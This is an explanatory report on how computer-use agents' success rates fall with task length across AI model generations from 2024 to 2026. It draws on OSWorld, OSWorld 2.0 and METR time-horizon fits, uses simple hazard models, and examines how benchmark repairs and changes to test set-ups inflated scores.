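# How the decline of computer-use success with task length has changed across AI model generations, 2024 to 2026

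## Computer-use agents and how their success is measured against task length

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and sending clicks, keystrokes or short pieces of code. It uses the same windows and menus as a person, so it can operate programs that have no API. Anthropic gave its Claude models this ability in 2024, OpenAI followed with its Operator agent, and computer use has since become a regular part of new model releases.

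Computer-use agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern for the models of early 2024, on tasks that mostly take a person a few minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported it again on tasks that can take hours. A length–success curve plots the share of tasks an agent completes against task length. It is hard to tell from published scores how this curve has changed between model generations, because of how the tests work.

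### How an agent works

An agent starts with an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot. The model generates reasoning about what the screen shows and what to do next, then an action, such as a click at a given pixel or the key combination that opens a terminal. The computer carries out the action, and the model receives a new screenshot. Each such round is a step. Some set-ups allow several actions in one step. For example, the agent can click a visible text field, type and press Enter without receiving a new screenshot in between.

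Xie and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t*, the computer's state includes every open file, setting and window, but the agent receives only an observation of that state, usually a screenshot. It then chooses an action that moves the computer to its next state. A screenshot does not show an unread email or the contents of a closed file, so on a long task the agent has to retain what it saw many steps ago. A screenshot also doesn't capture movement. One hotel-booking task in OSWorld 2.0 has a pop-up that keeps moving, so an agent can locate the close button correctly and still miss it because the button has moved before the click.

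### What happens in a benchmark run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in defining a computer-use task as a starting state of the desktop, an instruction and a verifier. The verifier is a program, or sometimes a second AI model, that scores the result.

In OSWorld, a script starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer that can be reset after every run), downloads the files and opens the applications, often so that the agent starts partway through a user's work. The agent then takes steps until it declares the task done, declares it impossible, or reaches the step limit, which ends the run. A script then checks the final state. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, it reads the browser's cookie data; for a spreadsheet task, it retrieves the saved file and inspects the contents.

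OSWorld does not penalise an agent for reaching the target state in an unintended way, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That seems fair to users, who rarely care about the route, but it complicates discussion of task length because an agent may find a much shorter path than the one the designers had in mind.

### OSWorld and its successor

OSWorld has 369 tasks, which its designers took from forums, tutorials and their own experience. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux system, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP. Thirty are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns credit for recognising this. According to XLANG Lab's project page, *OSWorld*, testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so many evaluations use 361. In a task of typical size, an image is already open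 in GIMP and the agent must fill its background layer with green. In one of the few long tasks, the agent must mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet.

By mid-2025, users of the benchmark had reported about 300 problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions had more than one reasonable reading, and some checks rejected correct work. For example, one task required double line spacing in a document's first two paragraphs, and a correct solution could either change the empty line between them or leave it alone. A team of about ten people spent two months on repairs and released the revised benchmark in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the team mostly changed the checks and rewrote instructions only where it had to, so that scores would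 stay comparable.

Epoch AI, however, reports that the July update changed most task instructions and that later edits changed another 10%. If the repairs made impossible tasks possible, later models gained points that don't reflect better ability. Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. Where such an error causes correct work to be marked as a failure, it lowers the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a perfect agent could reach.

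OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a separate benchmark rather than another repair of the original. Its 108 tasks are whole pieces of work, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and a policy document. It uses 31 purpose-built websites in place of real email, banking, team chat and other services, so the tests do not break when a real site changes. In some tasks, a new message arrives partway through and changes the requirements. In others, the agent must ask a simulated user for information missing from the computer.

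| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 (or 361) | 108 |
| Median human time | 112 seconds | about 1.6 hours |
| Agent steps per task | about 30 | 318 (Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step) |
| Applications per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Checks per task | mostly a single verdict | 27 on average |
| Step limit | 15 in 2024, later often 50 or 100 | 500 |

### Measuring the length of a task

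The table's human time for OSWorld, 112 seconds, was measured on beginners, while the 1.6 hours for OSWorld 2.0 is an estimate for a skilled user. The OSWorld time comes from timing computer science students who had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators each gave a range for every task, and Yuan and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator answered 10 to 30 minutes and the other 30 to 60, the midpoints are 20 and 45 and the task counts as 30 minutes long. Epoch AI suspects that many of the longest OSWorld times reflect students learning an unfamiliar program. If so, for any one person, the gap between the two benchmarks is probably larger than the factor of 48 that Yuan and colleagues give.

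Counting reference steps measures a task's length without depending on who was timed. For *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out by hand the shortest sequence of actions a typical user would need for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, and confirmed each sequence by performing it in the virtual machine. Tasks in GIMP need 2.8 actions on average, and tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc need 13.2. These averages fall to 2.0 and 4.5 if all actions possible from one screenshot count as a single step. Across the whole benchmark, the median is six single actions, according to Epoch AI, and only about 12% of tasks need more than 20.

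A reference count belongs to the task and stays the same whichever agent attempts it, but it reflects only one way of working. Outside tasks on the operating system itself, Abhyankar and colleagues mostly ruled out scripts because a typical user wouldn't write them. Agents may use them anyway. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. For example, filling every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it takes many steps with a mouse but only a few lines of Python.

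The number of steps the agent took is the easiest measure to collect but also the most misleading, because failing agents tend to repeat actions. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that three web agents, including Operator, took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed. In a run analyzed by Abhyankar and colleagues, the agent had to make Bing the default search engine. It used all 100 allowed steps and spent 72 of them in loops, clicking near the browser's tabs instead of in the settings pane.

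Suppose an agent attempts a hundred equally long tasks. It finishes half of them in ten steps each and gets stuck on the other half until it reaches the fifty-step limit. If success is plotted against the number of steps the agent took, it falls from 100% at ten steps to zero at fifty, even though the tasks were all the same length. An agent that gives up early when stuck would show the opposite pattern, with its failures concentrated at low step counts.

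The number of steps an agent takes also depends on how much it reasons. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the same OSWorld tasks with different amounts of reasoning. It averaged 56.0 steps per task at the low setting and 32.5 at the medium setting, where it also scored much higher. With less reasoning, the model kept repeating actions that had already failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

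Sending several actions per step also makes a run look shorter. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needs an average of 5.9 steps on the 50 OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected as representative, while Yuan and colleagues give roughly 30 for the full set. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps when each step holds one action. When it may combine actions, it averages 161 steps but issues 597 separate commands, or tool calls, to the computer, so its runs are shorter when measured in steps and longer when measured in tool calls.

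Human time and reference steps are the usable measures of task length for comparing model generations. Agent steps are still useful for studying cost and what happens when a run hits its limit.

The number of applications a task involves is separate from the number of steps it takes. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent took 202 steps to rebuild a machine part from an engineering drawing, using only the design program FreeCAD and a few supporting tools, whereas the expense claim spreads its evidence over five applications. The number of applications also depends partly on the agent. Based on the instructions and starting state alone, 64.8% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks need at least two applications or services. Including the extra tools that agents chose to open raises the share to 75.9%.

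### Finished and partly finished tasks

In one 493-step run of the expense-claim task, the agent read the reimbursement rules, matched receipts to bank charges, filled in five expense lines, attached three documents and submitted the claim. A few attachment images were missing and the location for a daily allowance was wrong. The run earned a partial score of 0.76, the weighted share of checks it passed, but it counts as a failure under binary completion, which requires every check to pass.

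An agent that did this well on every task would have a partial score of 76% and a binary completion rate of zero. The gap is smaller in real results. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent at the launch of OSWorld 2.0, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary completion rate of 20.6%. The number of checks contributes to this gap. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checks, it would pass all of them only 44% of the time (0.97^27). Checks on a real task are not independent, since one misread rule can spoil several fields, but an agent still has more ways to miss full completion when a task has more checks.

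Sources lead with different measures. Epoch AI charts binary completion for OSWorld 2.0, while Aggarwal and colleagues report average scores that include partial credit. Comparing the two directly would show a large gain between models where the actual gain may have been modest.

### Which part of the curve moved

A benchmark score is an average over the task lengths in the test. According to Epoch AI, about 12% of OSWorld tasks take more than 20 reference steps, so the overall score is roughly 0.88 times the success rate on shorter tasks plus 0.12 times the success rate on longer ones. A new model can therefore gain six points overall by doing about seven points better on the short tasks or fifty points better on the long ones. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that task length explains much of the difference between models on OSWorld. OSWorld 2.0 covers a different range of lengths, with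 tasks of up to six hours, but it has existed only since June 2026, and most of its published results come from models released in a single season.

On a logarithmic length axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the success curve can change in two simple ways. It can shift towards longer tasks while keeping its shape, so that a new model succeeds on two-hour tasks as often as the old one did on one-hour tasks, and on twenty-minute tasks as often as the old one did on ten-minute tasks. Or it can flatten, so that success falls by fewer percentage points with each doubling of length. Both changes raise the score, as does a gain confined to short tasks, so readers cannot tell from a higher score alone which part of the curve moved.

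## How fewer errors, better recovery and newly solvable tasks each change the curve

A new computer-use agent may complete more long tasks than its predecessor because it makes fewer errors, corrects a larger share of them, or can do tasks that the older agent could not do at all. A simple model of how runs fail shows how each improvement changes the curve of success rate against task length, and why some of these improvements cannot be told apart from final scores alone.

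### Errors and repairs

Let the per-step error rate, *e*, be the chance that a given step introduces an error that would spoil the task if the agent did nothing about it. Let the recovery rate, *r*, be the share of such errors that the agent later notices and repairs. Each step then has a chance of e(1 − r) of doing lasting damage. Statisticians call this chance of failing, per unit of length, the hazard. If steps fail independently and a single unrepaired error fails the task, the chance of completing a task of L steps is

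S(L) = (1 − e(1 − r))^L ≈ exp(−e(1 − r)L)

where exp is the exponential function, so that exp(−1) is about 0.37. The right-hand side is always slightly too high, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows for steps without recovery, but the difference is negligible when lasting errors are rare.

An agent that makes errors on 1.2% of steps and never repairs them completes about 30% of 100-step tasks. Halving its error rate to 0.6% raises this to about 55%, and so does repairing half of its errors while the error rate stays at 1.2%. Both improvements produce the same curve at every task length because the formula depends only on the product e(1 − r), the rate of unrepaired errors per step. Final scores therefore cannot distinguish the two improved agents, however many tasks the benchmark has.

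The two agents' runs do differ in their errors. Over 100 steps, the careful agent makes 0.6 errors on average and repairs none, while the agent that recovers makes 1.2 and repairs half. To see this difference, someone has to mark the errors in the runs, including the successful ones.

Failed runs alone give a distorted picture of recovery. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, something flagged that the work had gone off course, but no response removed the damage. This illustrates that recovery requires repairing an error as well as noticing it. It doesn't mean that the recovery rate was zero, because the annotations followed the fault that led to each failure, and a fully repaired error would not have led to one.

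Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, sorted failed runs on software tasks by cause in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by OpenAI's o1. The newer model probably adapted better to its mistakes, but these counts don't give a recovery rate for either model.

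### Tasks that the agent cannot do

Real tasks of the same length differ in their chance of success, though this section has so far assumed that they don't. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

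The model therefore needs a third quantity, *q*, for the share of tasks that the agent can do at all:

S(L) = q · exp(−e(1 − r)L)

An agent that lacks a task's central skill, such as reading a technical drawing, will fail however careful it is. In practice, a missing skill is hard to distinguish from a low success rate. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail six times in a row about a quarter of the time, so it may be capable of a task it has never completed.

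Suppose an agent can do 60% of tasks and has a hazard of 0.6% per step. The table shows its success rates at 30 and 318 steps, roughly the average run lengths on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and how those rates change if the agent can do more tasks or its hazard falls.

| | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 9% |
| Hazard halved | 55% | 23% |
| Solvable share raised from 60% to 90% | 75% | 13% |

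Making more tasks solvable adds 25 points on the short tasks and about 4 on the long ones, while halving the hazard adds more on the long tasks than on the short ones. So if the solvable share *q* is the same at every length, a benchmark with a wide enough range of lengths can separate *q* from the hazard, though no range of lengths would let it separate errors from repairs.

As tasks get longer, *q* probably falls, because a longer task has more places where it can require something the agent cannot do. *LEAD* (2026) reports examples of this in puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, but on other puzzles, both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 went wrong more than half the time on a few "hard steps", despite making almost no errors on most steps. Taking a majority vote over several runs did not remove these errors, because they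 were consistent. The hard steps differed between models, which suggests that they reflect gaps in a model's abilities more than something inherent in the puzzle.

Suppose that each step has a 0.2% chance of being impossible for the agent. Then *q* is about exp(−0.002L), or 94% at 30 steps and 53% at 318. If ordinary errors add a hazard of 0.4%, the product is exp(−0.006L). An agent that can do every step but has an error hazard of 0.6% produces the same curve. In this case, we cannot tell from final scores whether a model has learned new skills or become more careful.

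The error rate may not be constant either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of AI agents for business decisions, found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. If computer-use agents behave similarly, a constant error rate estimated on short tasks will overestimate success on long ones. The formula is still useful as a baseline for measuring departures from it.

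### Why a shift can look like flattening

If an agent can do every task and its hazard (the chance of failing at each step) is constant, completing 83.5% of 30-step tasks implies a hazard of about 0.6% per step. That agent should complete 15% of 318-step tasks. Halving the hazard would raise success to 91% on the short tasks and 38% on the long ones, gains of about 8 and 24 points.

The new agent's curve is the old one with every point moved to twice the length. The new agent does exactly as well at 60 steps as the old one did at 30, and as well at 636 steps as the old one did at 318. On a logarithmic axis, the curve shifts without flattening. On a linear axis it does look flatter, falling by 53 points between the two lengths where the old one fell by 69, but this doesn't mean the new agent copes better with length in particular.

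Even on a logarithmic axis, comparing scores at two fixed task lengths, as when comparing two benchmarks, can still lead to the same mistake. The next table continues the example in both directions, halving the hazard each time.

| Hazard per step | 30 steps | 318 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 49% | under 0.1% | 49 points |
| 1.2% | 70% | 2% | 68 points |
| 0.6% | 83.5% | 15% | 69 points |
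| 0.3% | 91% | 38% | 53 points |
| 0.15% | 96% | 62% | 34 points |

The difference between the two columns widens and then narrows, even though the same thing happens in every row. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, and the difference is largest when the steep middle of the curve falls between the two lengths. A reader would conclude from the top two rows alone that long tasks were falling behind, and from the bottom three alone that they were catching up.

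A better test is to divide the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A shift in the curve multiplies both lengths by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. If the curve flattens, the two lengths move apart and the ratio falls.

### METR's fitted curve

METR's measurements of software agents come in this form. For Kwa and colleagues, skilled professionals worked on most of a set of 170 tasks against the clock, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. The tasks range from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of length:

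S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The slope β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so they are 1 to 1 at *h*, 1 to 2 at 2*h* and 1 to 4 at 4*h*. With a smaller β, the odds fall more slowly. The curve shifts toward longer tasks when a new model generation raises *h* without changing β, and it flattens when β falls.

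The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so its ratio to the 50% horizon, h, depends only on the slope, β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Kwa and colleagues tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. That ratio of about a quarter implies a slope of about 1. Across all their models from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. So on software tasks, the curve mostly shifted toward longer tasks over those six years, with little change in slope.

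### Constant and declining hazards

The logistic curve describes the results but doesn't explain why agents fail. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks.

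This is the earlier formula with every task assumed solvable and length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. The hazard per minute is the hazard per step times the number of steps the agent takes per minute of human work, so an agent can also shift its curve by taking fewer steps. If it replaces twenty clicks with one short script that is less error-prone than the twenty clicks together, it will succeed on longer tasks even though its error rate per step has not improved.

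Ord found that a constant hazard fits METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. It predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the margin of error. Human results fit less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they should have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

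In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible form, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale *s* moves the curve along a logarithmic axis, and the shape κ determines its steepness. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, with values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people.

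Whether the curve is flattening depends mostly on whether its shape changes as models get stronger. Hamilton found no correlation between shape and model size, and no strong correlation between shape and accuracy. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, which shifts the curve. However, Hamilton warned that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for early models that fail almost immediately.

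In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. He put its typical value at about 0.6, the low end of Hamilton's range for leading models, and agreed that it had changed little over the years.

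The revision affects Ord's earlier argument that lowering the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the form of the curve. This holds exactly only for a constant hazard. On a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, halving the hazard throughout multiplies every horizon by about 3.2. The curve still shifts along a logarithmic time axis without changing shape, but it shifts further, so the growth in horizons would overstate the fall in the hazard.

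Although the three forms come from different ideas about failure, they are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. The table compares them for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Logistic curve, β = 1 | 80% | 20% | 36 seconds |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |

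Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. A Weibull shape parameter below 1 is therefore best read as describing how steeply success falls across tasks of different lengths.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the disputed slope

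Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to break the pattern. In December 2025, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, METR's highest estimate up to then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR attributed the gap to a flatter logistic curve, with the model's advantage concentrated on longer tasks. The two horizons imply a slope of about 0.58, which means the odds of success would fall by a third instead of a half with each doubling of task length.

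Ord had expected Hamilton's method to show the same thing, with a shape closer to the human value. Instead, it gave Opus 4.5 a shape similar to that of other models, which puzzled Ord. Noise is a plausible reason, since the 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from about 2 to 21 hours. In January, METR (2026) repeated the measurement on a larger set of tasks, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours.

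The 80% horizon depends even more on the method. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed the data with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Commenting on it, a METR researcher compared three estimates for what was probably Opus 4.5. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, while METR's curve gave 42 minutes. The researcher added that noise in the human completion times makes METR's slopes too shallow. If some tasks listed as taking four hours really take one, success appears to fall more slowly with length than it does.

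METR (2026) reported in March that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 still had a shallow curve after the correction. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

METR then counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, so the implied slope rose to at least 0.9. Nearly all of the apparent flattening depended on failures on short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so it can only fit a few failures there by becoming shallower everywhere. METR's tasks also stop at about 30 hours,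 which leaves little data for estimating the long-task end of the curve for a model this strong.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis from before the correction, finds the opposite: fitted slopes have been getting flatter over time, and Opus 4.5 has roughly reached the slope of METR's human testers. The trend is weak, though. Time explains only about 30% of the variation in slopes, even among OpenAI's models with the two oldest excluded. The slopes also depend on the choice of tasks. Zhao's fits to METR's original task set give slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, but on the larger set only one of 20 models has a slope above 1.

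METR's March analysis included a more direct test. METR hid one group of related tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Of all the variants it tried, the one that gave every model the same slope predicted best. A shift of the curve with no flattening therefore describes progress on these tasks adequately, though noise could hide small real differences in slope.

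All of these fits use tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent can complete every task in METR's original set by editing text through a command line, and most of the longer ones require no vision. A computer-use agent can misread a screenshot or click in the wrong place, and these errors may accumulate differently from errors in command-line work. METR expects horizons to vary widely between domains.

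The problem with easy tasks would probably be worse on computer-use benchmarks. Suppose the faulty tasks Epoch AI found in OSWorld reduce an agent's measured success rate to 90% of its true rate at every length, and its true curve has a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour. The agent would score 89% on one-minute tasks and 18% on four-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of only 0.65, which would look like substantial flattening even though the true curve had not flattened.

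## Success on tasks of a few minutes, 2024 to 2026

Between April 2024 and August 2026, the best score by a single model on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 86%. Half of the benchmark's tasks take a person less than two minutes, so these scores measure success on short tasks. The human baseline is 72.36%, the score of the computer science students whom Xie and colleagues timed in 2024.

The table gives two kinds of score. Laboratories publish their own scores when they release a model, and Steel.dev collects them. The OSWorld team publishes official results obtained under uniform settings, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces these up to early August.

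| Release | Model | Laboratory's score | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 (best in the OSWorld paper) | – | 12.24% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator agent | 38.1% | 30.5% (API version) |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 35.6% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 41.4% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 62.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | – |
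| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | – |

GPT-4's score and OpenAI's 38.1% come from the original OSWorld, and the other scores come from OSWorld-Verified. GPT-4 could take up to 15 steps per task, while the later official runs in the table allowed up to 100.

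Of these models, Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to pass the human baseline, and by July 2026 the leading agents scored above 85%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). This doesn't show that they are better than a practised user, because the students who set the baseline had never used the programs before and worked on the original tasks, which contained errors.

### How much of the rise is real

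The table understates the progress in one respect. GPT-4 scored 12.24% using only the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and other elements in each window. The later models with official scores in the table used screenshots alone. The best model using screenshots alone in early 2024, a version of Google's Gemini, completed only 5.8% of tasks.

Other changes inflated the scores, including the repair of the benchmark in July 2025. Four agents have scores from before and after the repair at the same step limit. Abhyankar and colleagues list the earlier scores.

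| Agent | Step limit | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28% | 35.6% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 24.6% | 25.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 100 | 26.9% | 27.4% |

All four scores rose by between half a point and nearly eight points, although the models had not changed. The repairs may not explain the whole increase, since other details of the set-up may also have changed.

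Another jump came in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic changed how it runs the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that it fixed a bug in the tool the model uses to zoom in on part of the screen, and raised the limit on how much text the model may generate per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Anthropic then re-ran an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that it had been underreporting the model's performance, as the score rose from 79.6% to 85.4%.

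The same changes account for most of the apparent gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. LLM Stats lists Opus 4.7 at 78.0% and Opus 4.8 at 83.4%, a gain of 5.4 points. But Vellum gives 82.8% for Opus 4.7 after the changes, which reduces the gain to 0.6 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score varies by more than nine points depending on the set-up. Its official score is 72.1%, but it scores 78.5% in Anthropic's revised set-up and 81.5% in a framework from the company Pointer that also lets it run code. That range is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in the table, and the revised set-up probably accounts for about half of that gap.

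Most of the rise from 12% to 86% must still be real, because corrections of this size are too small to explain it. The corrections do matter for the smaller differences between 2026 scores, especially those since June. Where the official results include repeated runs of one agent, the standard deviation is often between one and two points. Mythos Preview (85.4%), Fable 5 (85.0% or 86.0%) and Qwen3.8-Max (86.1%) are therefore too close to rank.

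### Success by human time

The most useful numbers on how success varied with task length are from 2024. Xie and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how long the students took. They reported the success of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The model worked with numbered boxes drawn over the elements on the screen, so it could choose a number instead of working out coordinates. It completed 11.77% of tasks overall, slightly below the best run.

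| Human time | Share of tasks | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 29% | 16.8% | 84.9% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 40% | 13.1% | 81.1% |
| Over 3 minutes | 30% | 4.6% | 49.6% |

GPT-4V's success rate fell by almost three quarters from the shortest group of tasks to the longest, but length explains little of its overall failure. It failed five out of six tasks that a beginner could finish in less than a minute. If it had done as well on every task as it did on those, its score would have risen by only five points, to 16.8%.

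Xie and colleagues describe the students' decline as slight by comparison, and in relative terms it was. But METR's logistic curve uses odds, and from the shortest group to the longest, GPT-4V's odds of success fell by a factor of about four while the students' fell by a factor of nearly six. These results therefore give no sign that the agent's curve was steeper than the human one. However, part of the human decline is built into the measure, because a student who struggled with a task would both take longer and be more likely to get it wrong, which puts that student's failures into the longest group.

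The agent's decline is also uncertain. About 111 tasks took more than three minutes, and GPT-4V completed the equivalent of five. With so few successes, its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 10%. Some of the five may have been luck, because the benchmark includes impossible tasks that an agent can pass by giving up. The 15-step limit probably lowered the success rate by cutting off some long tasks, although Xie and colleagues considered it enough for most.

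Nobody appears to have published the same split for a model from 2025 or 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* groups its results on tasks by how long they take a person, but its shortest group covers everything under 30 minutes. The longest group in the 2024 split starts at three minutes, so the two sets of groups cannot be joined into one curve.

The overall scores still give a lower bound on success on tasks of more than three minutes. Fable 5 failed 14% of tasks in its official run. If all of those failures were on these longer tasks, and the repairs left the mix of task lengths roughly unchanged, Fable 5 would have completed about 54% of the longer tasks. Even this worst case is far above GPT-4V's 4.6% and slightly above the students' 49.6%. Success on tasks of more than three minutes therefore rose by at least 49 points in a little over two years.

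By the same arithmetic, Fable 5's success rate could be as much as 46 points lower on the long tasks than on the shorter ones, or no lower at all if its failures were spread evenly. GPT-4V's rate fell by 10 points between the same two groups, so Fable 5's overall score doesn't show whether its decline in this range is steeper or flatter than GPT-4V's.

Existing data are enough to settle this. Xie and colleagues have published the records of all officially verified runs. Matching each result to the step counts in OSWorld-Human would show how success varies with task length for every model on the official list.

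### Steps needed and steps taken

Those step counts also fall in a narrow range. Only 5% of tasks need more than 50 single actions, according to Epoch AI. Agents in early 2025 took more steps than the tasks need, but still not many.

Abhyankar and colleagues measured the excess by weighting each completed task by the number of reference steps divided by the number of steps the agent took. Failed tasks count as zero, so an agent that never wasted a step would have a weighted score equal to its success rate. Agent S2, a framework that calls several models in turn, completed 41.4% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 but had a weighted score of 28.2%, which implies that it took about 1.5 times as many steps as necessary on the tasks it completed. Its weighted score was 17.4% against the stricter reference, which groups actions by screenshot, implying about 2.4 times as many steps as necessary. Abhyankar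 and colleagues report that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

GPT-4's figures from 2024 give almost the same factor as Agent S2's, 1.4 against the single-action reference. This doesn't show that efficiency stayed the same, because the factor covers only completed tasks, which tends to make an agent that completes only easy ones look more efficient. GPT-4 completed fewer than a third as many tasks as Agent S2, probably the simplest ones, and its limit of 15 steps ruled out long detours.

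Wasted steps lower the success rate only slightly on tasks this short. The agent in the earlier example, which does lasting damage on 1.2% of its steps, would complete 93% of six-step tasks, and 90% if it needed nine steps to do the work of six. On a task that should take 200 steps, needing the same 50% more steps would cut its success rate from 9% to 3%.

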